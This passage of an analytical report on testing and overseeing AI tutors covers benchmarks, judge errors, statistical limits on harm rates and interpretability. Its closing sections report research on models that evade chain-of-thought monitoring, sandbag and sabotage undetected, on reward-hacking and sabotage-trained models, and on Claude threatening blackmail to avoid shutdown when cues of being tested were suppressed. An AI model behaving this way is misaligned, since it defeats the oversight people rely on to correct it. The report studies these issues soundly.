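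| Study | Who was the student? | Who judged? | What does the percentage count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* | Children in 60 dialogues, a language model in 132 | Four trained annotators | Replies that met a teaching standard |
| *SafeTutors* | Simulated students who provoke bad tutoring | Three language models | Replies or conversations with a given type of harm |
| *EduGuard* | Nobody; instructors and assistants wrote the questions | Three teaching assistants | Correct replies |
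| *TutorCaseBench* | Simulated students drawn from case studies | One language model | Responses that matched an approach known to have worked |
| StudentBench | Paid adult participants | The students themselves | Practice answers that students disputed |

Most of these tests measure how a tutor behaves in a given situation, not how often that situation arises. Mussabayev and colleagues made nine kinds of student behaviour equally common, so that rare ones such as distraction would appear often enough to measure. Estimating a failure rate for a real classroom also requires knowing how often students behave in each of these ways. Suppose a tutor mishandles 40% of messages from upset students, and one message in 200 comes from an upset student. Those failures would be only 0.2% of all messages, but still 2,000 in every million.

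Programs that grade AI tutors also make mistakes. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which more than 50 teams built programs to grade tutors' replies. The organisers compared each program's grades with those of human annotators. The main measure gave equal weight to each of three grades ("yes", "to some extent" and "no"), so that a program couldn't do well just by choosing the most common one. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the top scores were 71.8 for judging whether a tutor had identified a mistake and 58.3 for judging the tutor's guidance. Programs did much better at a separate task, recognising which tutor had written a reply, where the top score was 97.0.

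Mussabayev and colleagues tested their own judge, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, on conversations with known good and bad replies. It was right 84.4% of the time overall, but only 77% on whether a tutor had revealed too much. It was more likely to fault a good reply than to miss a bad one. A small difference between two AI tutors could therefore come from the judge's errors, and a benchmark that uses such a judge may make both tutors look worse than they are.

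Some of the results also come from older models. GPT-4, which tended to reveal answers, was released in 2023, and *TutorBench*'s 55.7% belongs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was already in *TutorCaseBench*. Newer models may do better on both measures. The results from Qwen and GPT-5-mini suggest that newer models state fewer falsehoods. We have less evidence that they are better at judging what a student needs, since GPT-5-mini did badly in longer conversations and even Claude Opus 4.7 missed the documented approaches in 44% of cases.

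### Young children, other languages and interpretive subjects

Young children rarely appear in these tests. The 60 elementary-school dialogues in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* involved real children, but the models only added a reply to a child's earlier conversation with a human tutor. Other benchmarks use simulated children. *TutorCaseBench* cites research showing that simulated students are unnaturally attentive and articulate, seldom get frustrated and accept feedback without resistance. A seven-year-old who can barely type is unlikely to behave this way, so the published rates probably make AI tutors look better than they would be with young children.

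Most of the tests are also in English, but 60 of the 600 questions in *EduGuard* mixed Bangla and English. In a sample of its errors, 18% occurred because a student had written a programming term in Bangla, using English letters, and the software couldn't match it to the English course material. That is a larger share than the 10% of questions that mixed the two languages. The Chinese exam in *From 50% to Mastery in 3 Days* tested whether models could solve problems, not whether they could teach.

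The choice of subjects is equally narrow. Scale AI's *TutorBench* covers six STEM subjects, *SafeTutors* covers maths, physics and chemistry, and *EduGuard* covers programming. Even the questions in StudentBench's Verbal section have definite answers. A tutor discussing a poem or the causes of a war can mislead a student by dismissing a reasonable interpretation or presenting a disputed one as fact. Measuring how often this happens would require judges to agree on which interpretations are reasonable. Even for school maths, annotators in the pilot for *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* reached an agreement of only 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

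## How reliable must a tutor be, and how could that be shown?

A tutor's failure rate can't show whether it is reliable enough until someone decides what rate to accept, and no single rate suits every kind of failure. If a tutor says that 7 × 8 is 54 and corrects itself in the next message, the student loses half a minute. If a child mentions being hit at home and the tutor replies with another fractions question, the child may never raise it again. A school could reasonably accept the first kind of failure once in every few hundred messages and want the second almost never to happen.

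A school can make this judgement explicit by giving each failure a weight. Suppose it considers one missed disclosure of abuse as bad as 100,000 corrected slips. If a tutor makes one such slip in every 1,000 messages, its slips do as much harm as missing one disclosure in every 100 million messages. The figure of 100,000 is a moral judgement and cannot be derived from statistics. Many failures fall between these two in seriousness, and their weight depends partly on whether anyone will notice them. A wrong formula does little damage if the next line of working exposes it, but it can lose a student marks if it goes unnoticed until the exam.

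For rare events, a failure rate is more useful as a share of those events than as a share of all messages. If one message in 100,000 discloses abuse, a tutor that missed every disclosure would fail in only 0.001% of its messages. To measure the share of disclosures a tutor misses, researchers have to write test disclosures or wait for real ones, and a seven-week maths trial may contain no real ones.

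Some developers already set different limits for different failures. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a programming tutor for two university courses. In tests, the limit was zero for complete solutions reaching a student and for students passing one of the tutor's exams by tricking the software. The tutor was allowed to give too much help in up to 5% of turns, and its automatic checks were allowed to send back up to 5% of its replies to honest questions for revision.

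### Matching a human tutor or meeting a fixed limit

One way to set a limit is to use the rate at which human tutors fail. This is sensible for ordinary teaching mistakes, because a student who is refused an AI tutor gets a human tutor or, more often, none. Claude Sonnet gave away the answer less often than expert human tutors did in the 2024 comparison, so it would be odd to keep it from students because it sometimes gave away the answer.

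It is hard to decide which humans to compare an AI tutor with. In the same comparison, experts pointed out mistakes far more often than novices did. For rare and serious failures, there is hardly any data on how often human tutors fail. If they send a harmful message once in a million, researchers would need many millions of their messages to measure that rate, and as many again from the software.

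An auditor can check the software against a fixed limit, such as one harmful message in a million, without studying any human tutors. But the number is somewhat arbitrary, and a very strict limit could deny help to students who have no other tutor. Comparing the software with human tutors works well for judging the quality of teaching, where its strengths can make up for its weaknesses. Fixed limits are better for serious harm, since good algebra lessons do not make up for mishandling a student's disclosure.

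Even an AI tutor that was as reliable as human tutors on average would carry a different kind of risk, because one model may teach everybody. Suppose each of 1,000 human tutors has a 1% chance of teaching negative numbers wrongly. About ten will, and the other tutors' students will be unaffected. If a single AI tutor with the same 1% chance teaches all of those students, there is a 99% chance that none of them learns the mistake and a 1% chance that they all do. The expected number of students who learn the mistake is the same, but if the AI tutor makes it, no student has a correctly taught classmate to compare notes with. However, the developer can correct the mistake for everyone at once, provided that somebody finds it.

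Buying models from several companies reduces this risk less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the three wrong options would produce agreement a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made similar errors on 568 forecasting questions, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Neither study tested tutoring, but both suggest that a model from a school's second supplier may make many of the same mistakes as the first.

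### What a clean record proves

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports no harmful messages among 3,617 drafts by LearnLM, although the researchers double-checked only the drafts that tutors had changed. Even if the count is right, it doesn't show that the true rate is zero, because a tutor that sends one harmful message in 10,000 would usually send 3,617 without one.

If each message has the same small chance *p* of being harmful, and the messages are independent, the chance that all *n* messages are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is very close to 3/*n*. Any higher rate would have produced at least one harmful message more than 95% of the time, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the rate. For this trial, the bound is 3/3,617, or about 0.083%.

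Even a rate this low could mean many harmful messages in a large programme. If 450,000 pupils each had three sessions a week, and the tutor sent 20 messages in each session, it would send 27 million messages a week. At a rate of 0.083%, about 22,000 of them would be harmful. This is not a forecast, and the true number could be zero. LearnLM may already be safe enough for such a programme, but the trial was too small to show it.

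To show that fewer than one message in a million is harmful, researchers would need to check about 3 million messages, roughly 830 times as many as in the trial, and find no harmful ones. If they found one, they would need about 4.7 million in total. A tutor with a rate of exactly one in a million would still send 27 harmful messages a week in the imagined programme. The programme would produce 3 million messages in less than a school day, but reading them at ten seconds each would take more than 8,000 hours, or about five years of one person's working time.

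The calculation also depends on the messages being independent, but messages in a conversation share a student, a topic and everything written so far, so if one goes wrong, the next is more likely to. In the extreme case, either every message in a session would be harmful or none would, and the trial would provide only one independent observation per session. The researchers analysed 467 sessions with LearnLM, so the upper bound would rise to about 0.64%, nearly eight times the original figure. If the danger depended mainly on the student, the sample size would be the 74 students in the tutoring group, and the trial could not rule out harm to 4% of students. The right bound probably lies between the original figure and these extremes. Any such bound applies only to teenagers studying maths.

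In the same trial, the supervising tutors caught five factual errors in the 3,617 drafts, a rate of about 0.14%. Even at that rate, a tutor could make a mistake with nearly every student over a school year. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a 20-message session is 1 − (1 − 5/3,617)²⁰, or 2.7%. A pupil with three such sessions a week would receive 2,000 messages in about 33 weeks, and the chance of at least one error in those messages is 94%.

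On average, each student would encounter between two and three errors. Few parents would mind if every error were like LearnLM's misreading of a student's answer. If errors cluster in certain topics, some students would encounter many more and others none. Five errors are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Using a 95% interval around that count, the chance of at least one error in 2,000 messages is between about 59% and almost 100%. The rate might also be higher without supervisors, because they corrected LearnLM's mistakes before the conversation could build on them.

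### Prewritten steps and checks by other software

Developers can lower the error rate by giving the language model less freedom. *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* describes an early example, MWPTutor, which teaches mathematical word problems. Before any lesson, GPT-4 writes several solutions to a problem, with one calculation per step. Ordinary software checks the arithmetic and discards any solution that contains a mistake or doesn't reach the known answer. In the lesson, the tutor first asks for the next step. If the student is stuck, it gives a hint, then a description of the calculation, and only then the result. The software rejects any hint that contains the result or a word such as "add", and GPT-4 must write another.

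One version of MWPTutor also stores all its messages in advance, so people can read every one before a student does. The other writes messages during the lesson. The developers tested both on 45 fairly hard problems with a simulated student:

| Tutor | Student reached the right answer | Tutor revealed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MWPTutor, stored messages | 96% | 11% |
| MWPTutor, live messages | 100% | 0% |
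| GPT-4 with instructions only | 82% | 0% |

In eight of the 45 problems, GPT-4 working alone accepted a wrong answer as correct, although its instructions contained the right one.

Prewritten steps cannot help with a reply that nobody foresaw or that the software misreads. In one problem, a student using the version with stored messages had to work out how much feed all the chickens needed for a day. The student calculated that 20 chickens needed 60 cups, then wrongly multiplied by three meals and answered 180. The software found 60 in the reply and told the student that 60 was correct, which gave away the answer and left the misunderstanding uncorrected. After reading the conversations, the developers decided not to try either version on real students until they had improved it.

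The method also works only on problems with steps. For a history question about the causes of the First World War, the developers suggest checking whether the student has mentioned certain key terms. A student who mentioned the assassination of Franz Ferdinand but blamed it on the wrong country would pass that check.

Giving a model the correct solution is not enough to make its feedback reliable if the model then writes freely. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes a mock statistics exam in Munich, where GPT-4 wrote feedback based on the instructors' solutions. The paper cites earlier research in which models made substantial errors even when given a correct solution, and gave different feedback to students with identical answers.

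A stronger safeguard is to let other software decide whether the answer is right. Pisan's tutor can run a student's program against a set of tests, and the language model is only allowed to explain the results. A separate program without a language model searches the tutor's replies for solution code. It also decodes scrambled text, because someone once got a model to encode the answer. But it misses solutions that the tutor splits across several blocks, describes in ordinary sentences or writes in another programming language. Calculators and test programs also can't detect that a student is close to tears, or that a correct explanation addresses the wrong misconception.

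### When one model reviews another

A second language model can look for some of these subtler failures, as the checking model in EduGuard does. The largest published account of such reviewing comes from MagicSchool, whose AI products serve millions of teachers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 21 automated evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure. They review replies afterwards to help the company improve its products, and do not block anything during a lesson.

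At first, the evaluators raised far too many alarms. Over six months, they reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model confirmed only 6% of them. On 2,482 invented test cases, they raised 4,002 alarms, of which only 24 were real. The team then rewrote the evaluators' instructions to cover only clear failures, chose a suitable model for each evaluator, and required most evaluators to find a failure several times in a row before raising an alarm. On the same test cases, alarms fell to 88, of which 43 were real.

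These changes could also have made the evaluators miss serious failures, so the team tested them on 570 replies it had written with blatant faults. The evaluators caught every one. The student safety set had 79 cases, enough to infer that the evaluators would catch at least about 95% of such cases. One of the smaller sets had only 12, enough to infer a rate of at least 73.5%. Real faults may be less obvious. Many of the evaluators also read only the tutor's reply, without the student's message, so they could not notice a tutor misreading the student's answer.

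A reviewing model is also least useful where it shares the tutor's misunderstandings. Suppose a tutor makes 100 errors, and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors it can recognise. Ten get through if it can recognise them all. But if it shares the misunderstanding behind half of them, it approves those 50 and misses five of the rest, so 55 get through. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model to mark another's answers. The marker overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and it often overrated models from the same company even more.

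Adding reviewers of the same kind helps less than their number suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested two copies of a judge model that differed only in the random starting point of their training, and found that the second copy contributed about 11% as much as an independent judge would have. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of automated judge made errors in the same places. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

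This also limits what an AI review can prove. If a language model reads the 3 million messages and finds nothing harmful, the result covers only the kinds of harm that the model can detect. People would still have to read a random sample of the messages it passed.

### Declining to answer and calling a person

A tutor that is unsure can decline to answer and point the student to a textbook or a teacher. This prevents only errors that the tutor or its checks suspect, not confident mistakes. It can also withhold good replies, and a stricter setting in EduGuard blocked more of them. Pisan counts excessive blocking as a failure because frustrated students may go back to an ordinary chatbot with no restrictions. A polite refusal may also be the worst reply to give a child in distress.

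Such cases call for escalation to a person. *A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human-AI cocreation* (2026) proposes one design for students under 18. Software screens each student's message before any language model sees it. If the message suggests that the student is at risk, the student privately receives a fixed acknowledgement and the educator receives an alert. This prevents a model from improvising a harmful reply, but both the acknowledgement and the alert depend on accurate screening.

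Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 sessions need a person. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity correctly flags 95% of those 50 sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,950. It therefore misses two or three sessions that need a person and raises 199 false alarms, so about four in five of its alarms are false.

In the imagined programme of 450,000 pupils, the detector would miss about 340 sessions a week and raise about 27,000 false alarms. Spending five minutes on each alarm, real or false, would take about 75 full-time staff. They would also risk the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, since most of what they read would be harmless. A specificity of 99.8% would cut the false alarms to about 20 per 10,000 sessions, but developers often reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, which makes the detector miss more students. MagicSchool's rule of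 repeated agreement works this way, and Rohlfs and colleagues warn that it would be unsuitable for screening live conversations.

Even a perfect detector can work only with what students type, and someone must be available to respond to its alerts. If a child is studying at eleven at night, the teacher may be asleep. A tutor that relies on escalating problems to a person is also not fully autonomous. The software could give students a helpline number instead, so the school wouldn't have to provide staff, but a person would still have to answer the calls.

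### Removing the supervisor in stages

A school could reduce supervision in stages, with levels between approving every message and monitoring none, and could reduce it further for some subjects and age groups than for others.

| What the supervisor does | What the school should know before going further |
|---|---|
| Approves every message | Supervisors catch errors that researchers plant in the drafts, and few drafts need serious correction |
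| Watches live and interrupts only to prevent harm | Conversations recover from small errors, and students do as well on unaided tests as they did with approved messages |
| Stays on call and reads a random sample afterwards | The detector catches nearly all test disclosures, and staff can keep up with its alarms |
| Reads a random sample, with nobody on call | Someone else would notice an emergency, or one is very unlikely |

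The second stage provides the most important evidence because it is the first in which the tutor's small mistakes reach students. At each stage, the school could randomly choose which classes move on and compare them with those that stay. This would show what the supervisor had been contributing, which the LearnLM trial could not do. Adults revising for an exam might reach the last stage quickly, while a class of eight-year-olds might stay at the second or third for years.

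Reviewing a random sample of messages catches common faults but often misses rare ones. Reviewers who read 1% of the imagined programme's messages would see 270,000 a week. A fault in one message per 10,000 would appear about 27 times in that sample. A fault in one message per million would appear only about once a month, and by then the tutor would have sent it to roughly 100 students.

All of this evidence applies only to the version of the tutor that was tested. When the company updates the model, the new version may fail in different ways. The models that review its replies change too. At MagicSchool, a supplier upgraded the model behind the evaluator for factual accuracy, and the share of replies that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The replies had not become worse, but the team had to spend time confirming that. A school or company should avoid changing the tutor and its reviewer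 together, or it won't know which one caused a change in the results.

Some retesting can be cheap. Pisan's tutor undergoes more than 500 automatic tests after every change to its software. In a further test, which costs less than a dollar a run, scripted students beg, argue and try to trick the tutor into giving up the answer, while a stronger model judges its replies. In the first run, the tutor appeared to stay within its limits on help only 54% of the time. Half of the apparent violations were the judge's mistakes, because it had not received the course materials that the tutor was citing. After several rounds of corrections, the tutor passed every turn.

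However, each run had only about two dozen turns, and by the 3/*n* rule, that many turns without a failure cannot exclude a failure rate of 12%. To show that the tutor meets its own limit of 5%, Pisan would need about 60 turns without a failure, which would still cost only a few dollars. The turns would have to be new, because if a developer keeps correcting a tutor until it passes a script, the pass shows little about how the tutor would do on other turns.

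A school can easily repeat a sixty-turn test after every update, but repeating a test of three million messages is hard unless the school relies on another model that misses some of the same errors. So the strictest limit that a school can verify depends on how long the company leaves the tutor unchanged.

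## How much of a tutor's reasoning must people be able to inspect?

Inspecting a tutor's reasoning could make some of this testing unnecessary. An engineer who could see that a tutor treats every wrong answer about fractions as a careless mistake could catch the problem before the tutor had taught thousands of children badly.

People may inspect a tutor to find out what it estimates about the student, why it chose a particular teaching move, or whether its behaviour serves something other than learning, such as the student's approval or time spent on the site. Suppose a tutor praises a wrong answer. It may have misjudged the answer, it may be following a rule to encourage struggling students, or its training may have rewarded replies that students like. The student sees the same message in each case, but the developer would have to fix a different part of the tutor.

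### A learner model that people can read

Many scripted tutoring systems estimate what a student knows with Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson described in 1994. The system stores one number for each skill, the probability that the student has mastered it, and updates that number after every answer. The update uses three other probabilities: the chance that a student who has mastered the skill answers wrong (a slip), the chance that a student who hasn't mastered it answers right (a guess), and the chance that a student who hadn't mastered it does so during this step (the learning probability).

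Suppose the system starts with a mastery probability of 0.40, and its designers have set slip at 0.10, guess at 0.20 and learning at 0.15. The student answers correctly. Either the student had mastered the skill and did not slip, which has a probability of 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, or the student had not mastered it and guessed, which has a probability of 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. These add up to 0.48, so the new estimate of mastery is 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75. The system then adds the chance that the student has just learned the skill, which gives 0.75 + (0.25 × 0.15) = 0.7875. After a wrong answer, the estimate would have fallen to about 0.08, and adding the chance of learning would have raised it to about 0.22.

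A teacher with a calculator can check every step and dispute the assumptions. For example, if the problems have four answer choices, a student who guesses blindly will be right 25% of the time, so a guess probability of 0.20 is too low. The table shows how much this difference matters after two correct answers.

| Estimated mastery | Guess = 0.20 | Guess = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.400 | 0.400 |
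| After one correct answer and the learning step | 0.788 | 0.750 |
| After two correct answers and the learning steps | 0.952 | 0.928 |

If the tutor moves on when mastery passes 0.95, the student on the left starts a new topic and the student on the right gets another problem. A parent who thinks the tutor is rushing their child could trace the decision to one number, and the developer could change that number.

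A readable estimate can still be wrong or too crude. One probability per skill cannot show whether a student reads "5 times more" as an instruction to add or cannot multiply. This simple version also assumes that students never forget. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on tutoring with language models, mentions later versions that allow for forgetting and the difficulty of each problem. It also describes deep knowledge tracing, in which a neural network learns from data how to represent the student's knowledge. The network's estimate is a long list of unlabeled numbers, so a teacher cannot check it by hand.

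A tutor that consists only of a language model stores no such estimate. The model receives the conversation and produces a reply, without a readable record of what it has inferred about the student. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) adds that these models have no mechanism for tracking how a student's knowledge changes over time, and that further training on educational data does not fully solve this.

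Developers can ask the model to write its estimate down, but they then need a way to check it. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) proposes a method in which a language model reads a student's past answers and summarises in ordinary words what the student knows. A second model uses only that summary to predict the student's answers to other questions. If the summary leaves out an important misconception, the predictions become less accurate. Teachers can read the summary and have some evidence that it is accurate, and it can express things that a single probability cannot.

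However, an accurate summary of the learner does not show that the tutor uses it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* warns that a tutor may not personalise its teaching even when it has information about the learner, and recommends testing whether the tutor teaches differently when its estimate of the learner changes. It cites Borchers and Shou's study, in which language models showed limited sensitivity to students' errors.

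### Tutors designed for inspection

Some developers make the teaching procedure readable as well. In *AI2T*, a teacher or other author solves a few problems step by step, then marks the software's attempts at new ones. The software learns explicit rules from these examples, such as when to carry a 1 in addition or when two fractions need a common denominator. It then uses the rules to check each step of a student's work. Earlier estimates were that programming this kind of tutor takes 200 to 300 hours for each hour of teaching.

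*STAND* (Weitekamp, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software also estimates its certainty about each step. Ordinary rule-learning programs pick one rule that fits the examples, even if others fit about as well, whereas STAND keeps all the good candidates. Suppose an author has marked carrying as correct in two columns, which add up to 12 and 15 and both have a 7 on top. "Carry when the total has two digits" and "carry when the top digit is 7" both fit. If the next column has a 7 on top but adds up to 9, the rules disagree, and the author can see from the low certainty that the software needs more examples like this one. The certainty score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One reflects how closely the new case matches earlier cases with the same verdict, and the other how far the candidate rules agree on where the case belongs.

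In the main user study in *AI2T*, ten people, six of them with little programming experience, each tried to build one tutor for addition and one for fractions. To score 100%, a tutor had to accept every correct next step and no incorrect ones across 100 new problems. Eight people built addition tutors that did this and five built fraction tutors that did, with a median time of 22 minutes for each subject. But two people made mistakes during training that they did not find, and their fraction tutors scored about 40%.

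The certainty scores were fairly trustworthy in simulations, where a program marked the software's attempts without error. Weitekamp and colleagues found that steps with a certainty of 100% were correct 99.71% of the time on artificial data designed to be difficult. After 25 examples, accuracy was above 99.4% on addition, fractions and a strategy game.

The researchers hid the rules from the people who built these tutors, partly because reading such rules takes some programming skill. The builders judged their tutors by watching them solve problems, and four also used the certainty scores. So even though the rules were readable, the builders came to trust their tutors through tests. The rules would be more useful after a failure, when a programmer could look for the faulty one.

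This reliability requires giving up a lot of flexibility. The researchers tested the software on only two arithmetic topics and did not use it to teach students. Someone must first program the basic operations from which the software builds its rules, and it cannot yet handle word problems or diagrams. It also could not explain to a student why a common denominator is needed.

*From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) describes a tutor in which fixed rules make the teaching decisions and a language model only puts them into words. The rules choose each move using Bayesian knowledge tracing, which estimates the student's mastery of each skill. For example, if the student has not yet tried the problem, one rule blocks any hint that another rule proposes. When mastery passes 0.95, the tutor moves on to a new problem. A log records each decision, so a developer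 investigating a bad reply can see whether the estimate, the rule or the wording was at fault.

Kadir compared this tutor with one in which the same model, GPT-4o-mini, also made the decisions. Six educators and researchers each read 24 pairs of conversations and preferred the rule-based tutor in 91.7% of their comparisons. In 2,400 simulations, the rule-based tutor always followed the rule that students must try before getting hints, while the other tutor followed it 62.4% of the time. The perfect score was expected because the software enforces the rule, but it confirms that the enforcement worked.

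The simulated students' estimated mastery rose by 0.70 with the ordinary tutor and by 0.40 with the rule-based tutor. Kadir argues that the ordinary tutor inflated its figure by giving far more help, an average of 6.8 hints per conversation compared with 0.44. That is plausible, because unrestricted help raised practice scores but lowered exam scores in the Turkish trial. But no real student took an unaided test in this study, so the rules may have prevented excessive help or withheld help that students needed. Someone reading a log could see that the tutor refused a hint because of a rule, but not whether the rule was a good one.

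The rules also made the tutor clumsy with easy problems. Some reviewers preferred the ordinary tutor on sums such as 3 + 0, where the rule-based tutor offered unnecessary support. The language model is instructed not to change the decision, but it could still word a small hint in a way that gives away the answer. Someone would have to compare the log with the actual message to notice.

### What written reasoning reveals

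Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they reply. A tutor might write that the student has probably added the denominators, so it should ask whether a half or a fifth is larger. A developer could learn a lot from such notes when a lesson goes wrong. But the model generates the notes too, and they may leave out what determined the reply.

Written reasoning may also be getting less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed.

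These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to hide something, and nobody has a reason to give a maths tutor such instructions. Astra also behaved better overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. A school would therefore choose Astra if it cared only about tested behaviour, but might choose Sol if it insisted on readable reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

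Fortune (2026) reported that some outside experts were concerned about Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly and so allows more reasoning without written steps. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning at all.

### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

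Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model while it produces a reply. One common tool is a probe, a small program trained to predict something, such as the user's age, from those numbers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes to display a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a percentage for its confidence in each. Users could correct an estimate, and the chatbot then rewrote its answer. A similar display might reveal that an AI tutor was simplifying its explanations because it had inferred that a student was poor.

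*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) offers stronger evidence that these hidden estimates affect behaviour. In its experiments, changing a model's internal estimate of a user's intentions changed whether the model refused the same harmful request. The method finds only the attributes that researchers ask about, so it could miss an estimate that nobody anticipated.

It would be useful to read what a tutor has inferred about the student's knowledge. Suppose a probe predicts from a tutor's internal activity that a student is confusing area with perimeter. The probe may be reacting only to the presence of both words in the conversation. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites research in which probes scored well by exploiting superficial cues or by detecting information that the model did not use. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) similarly treats probes primarily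 as a way to locate information rather than as evidence of what causes a reply.

To establish what caused a tutor's reply, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether the reply changes. This can be difficult even after a probe has detected a concept in that activity. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) found that reading a model's activity detected concepts better than asking the model directly, but that the pattern that reveals a concept can be very different from the one that changes the model's behaviour.

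Researchers have begun to alter the activity of tutoring models, but mainly to change their style. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) used conversations with human tutors to shift a model towards particular tutors' habits. The method includes no principles of good teaching, so it could presumably imitate a poor tutor as closely as a good one. *Persona Matters* (2026) altered the personality traits of models that answered or marked short questions, and describes the effects of such changes on educational tasks as "largely unexplored". Neither study changed a tutor's estimate of what a student knows and then checked whether its teaching changed accordingly.

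### Looking for aims other than learning

The best recent evidence about hidden aims comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later, averaging over a thousand varied texts. They could then list the words whose patterns were strongest at any moment, including words the model never wrote.

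Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, so the pattern had helped to produce the answer. In another case, the lens showed "ERROR" while Claude was reading code with a mistake that nobody had pointed out. A similar reading might show whether a programming tutor had detected a student's bug before deciding what to say.

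Gurnee and colleagues also examined models whose faulty aims they already knew. One had learned to write subtly sabotaged code, and the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" even when the model's output looked unremarkable. Another had learned to satisfy the biases of the programs that score replies during training, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". A tutor that had learned to please students during training might leave similar traces, but nobody has yet looked for them in a tutor.

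A clean reading from the lens would be weak evidence that a tutor was not trying to keep the student talking. The lens identifies concepts that correspond to single units of the model's vocabulary, usually words or parts of words, and that aim does not correspond to one. It also captures less than a tenth of the model's activity. Anthropic found that much practised behaviour bypasses this part of the network. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, Claude named the wrong language but still continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish. An ingrained habit of flattering students might bypass it in the same way.

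Anthropic was studying its own models, but Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weights model. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so a school could not apply it to a closed commercial tutor without the company's help.

Sometimes it is enough to read a tutor's instructions or ask how it was trained. An observer of the British trial might have mistaken LearnLM's needless follow-up questions for an attempt to prolong the session, but its ambiguous instructions were a simpler explanation. A school can also ask what a company rewarded when it trained its tutor. If the company rewarded minutes of use or students' ratings, the school has reason to worry, even without examining the model's internals. These checks cannot rule out unintended aims that emerged in training.

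### Could tests replace inspection?

Schools already trust teachers whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Head teachers judge them by watching lessons, looking at results and listening to complaints. Teachers can explain their decisions, but an explanation given afterwards may be incomplete or mistaken. One could argue that schools should judge an AI tutor by its results too, because demanding to inspect its reasoning would set a standard that no human tutor meets.

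Software is easier to test than a teacher in some ways, because an auditor can replay the same conversation a thousand times and change one detail each time. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) builds on the idea that a system's visible choices can reveal what it has stored about a user. An auditor could, for instance, give a tutor the same wrong answer from imaginary students with different backgrounds and compare its replies. If the tutor offered easier problems to students whose backgrounds suggested they were poor, the school could tell that something was wrong without probing the tutor's internal workings.

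But language models fail in stranger ways than teachers do. People have long experience of how teachers fail, and can usually infer something about how a teacher will behave in one situation from how they behave in another. LearnLM handled thousands of teaching messages competently and then inserted a stray Chinese word into one of them. A model's good performance on one kind of message is therefore weaker evidence than a teacher's would be of good performance on another kind.

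Tests work best when the task is narrow and the result appears quickly. In StudentBench, nobody knew how the AI tutors represented their students, but the students' answers to GRE questions without help showed that they had learned. Tests can also settle many disputes about teaching moves. A company that randomly gives some students a hint and others an easier problem can find out which helps more on average, even if nobody knows why the tutor used to give hints more often. If students rate a new version of a tutor higher and spend more time with it, but their unaided scores don't rise, the company has found a fault, even though it doesn't yet know the cause.

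The main objection is that tests cover only the situations someone has tried. In one Anthropic test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never threatened blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns associated with being in a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on signs that the situation was staged.

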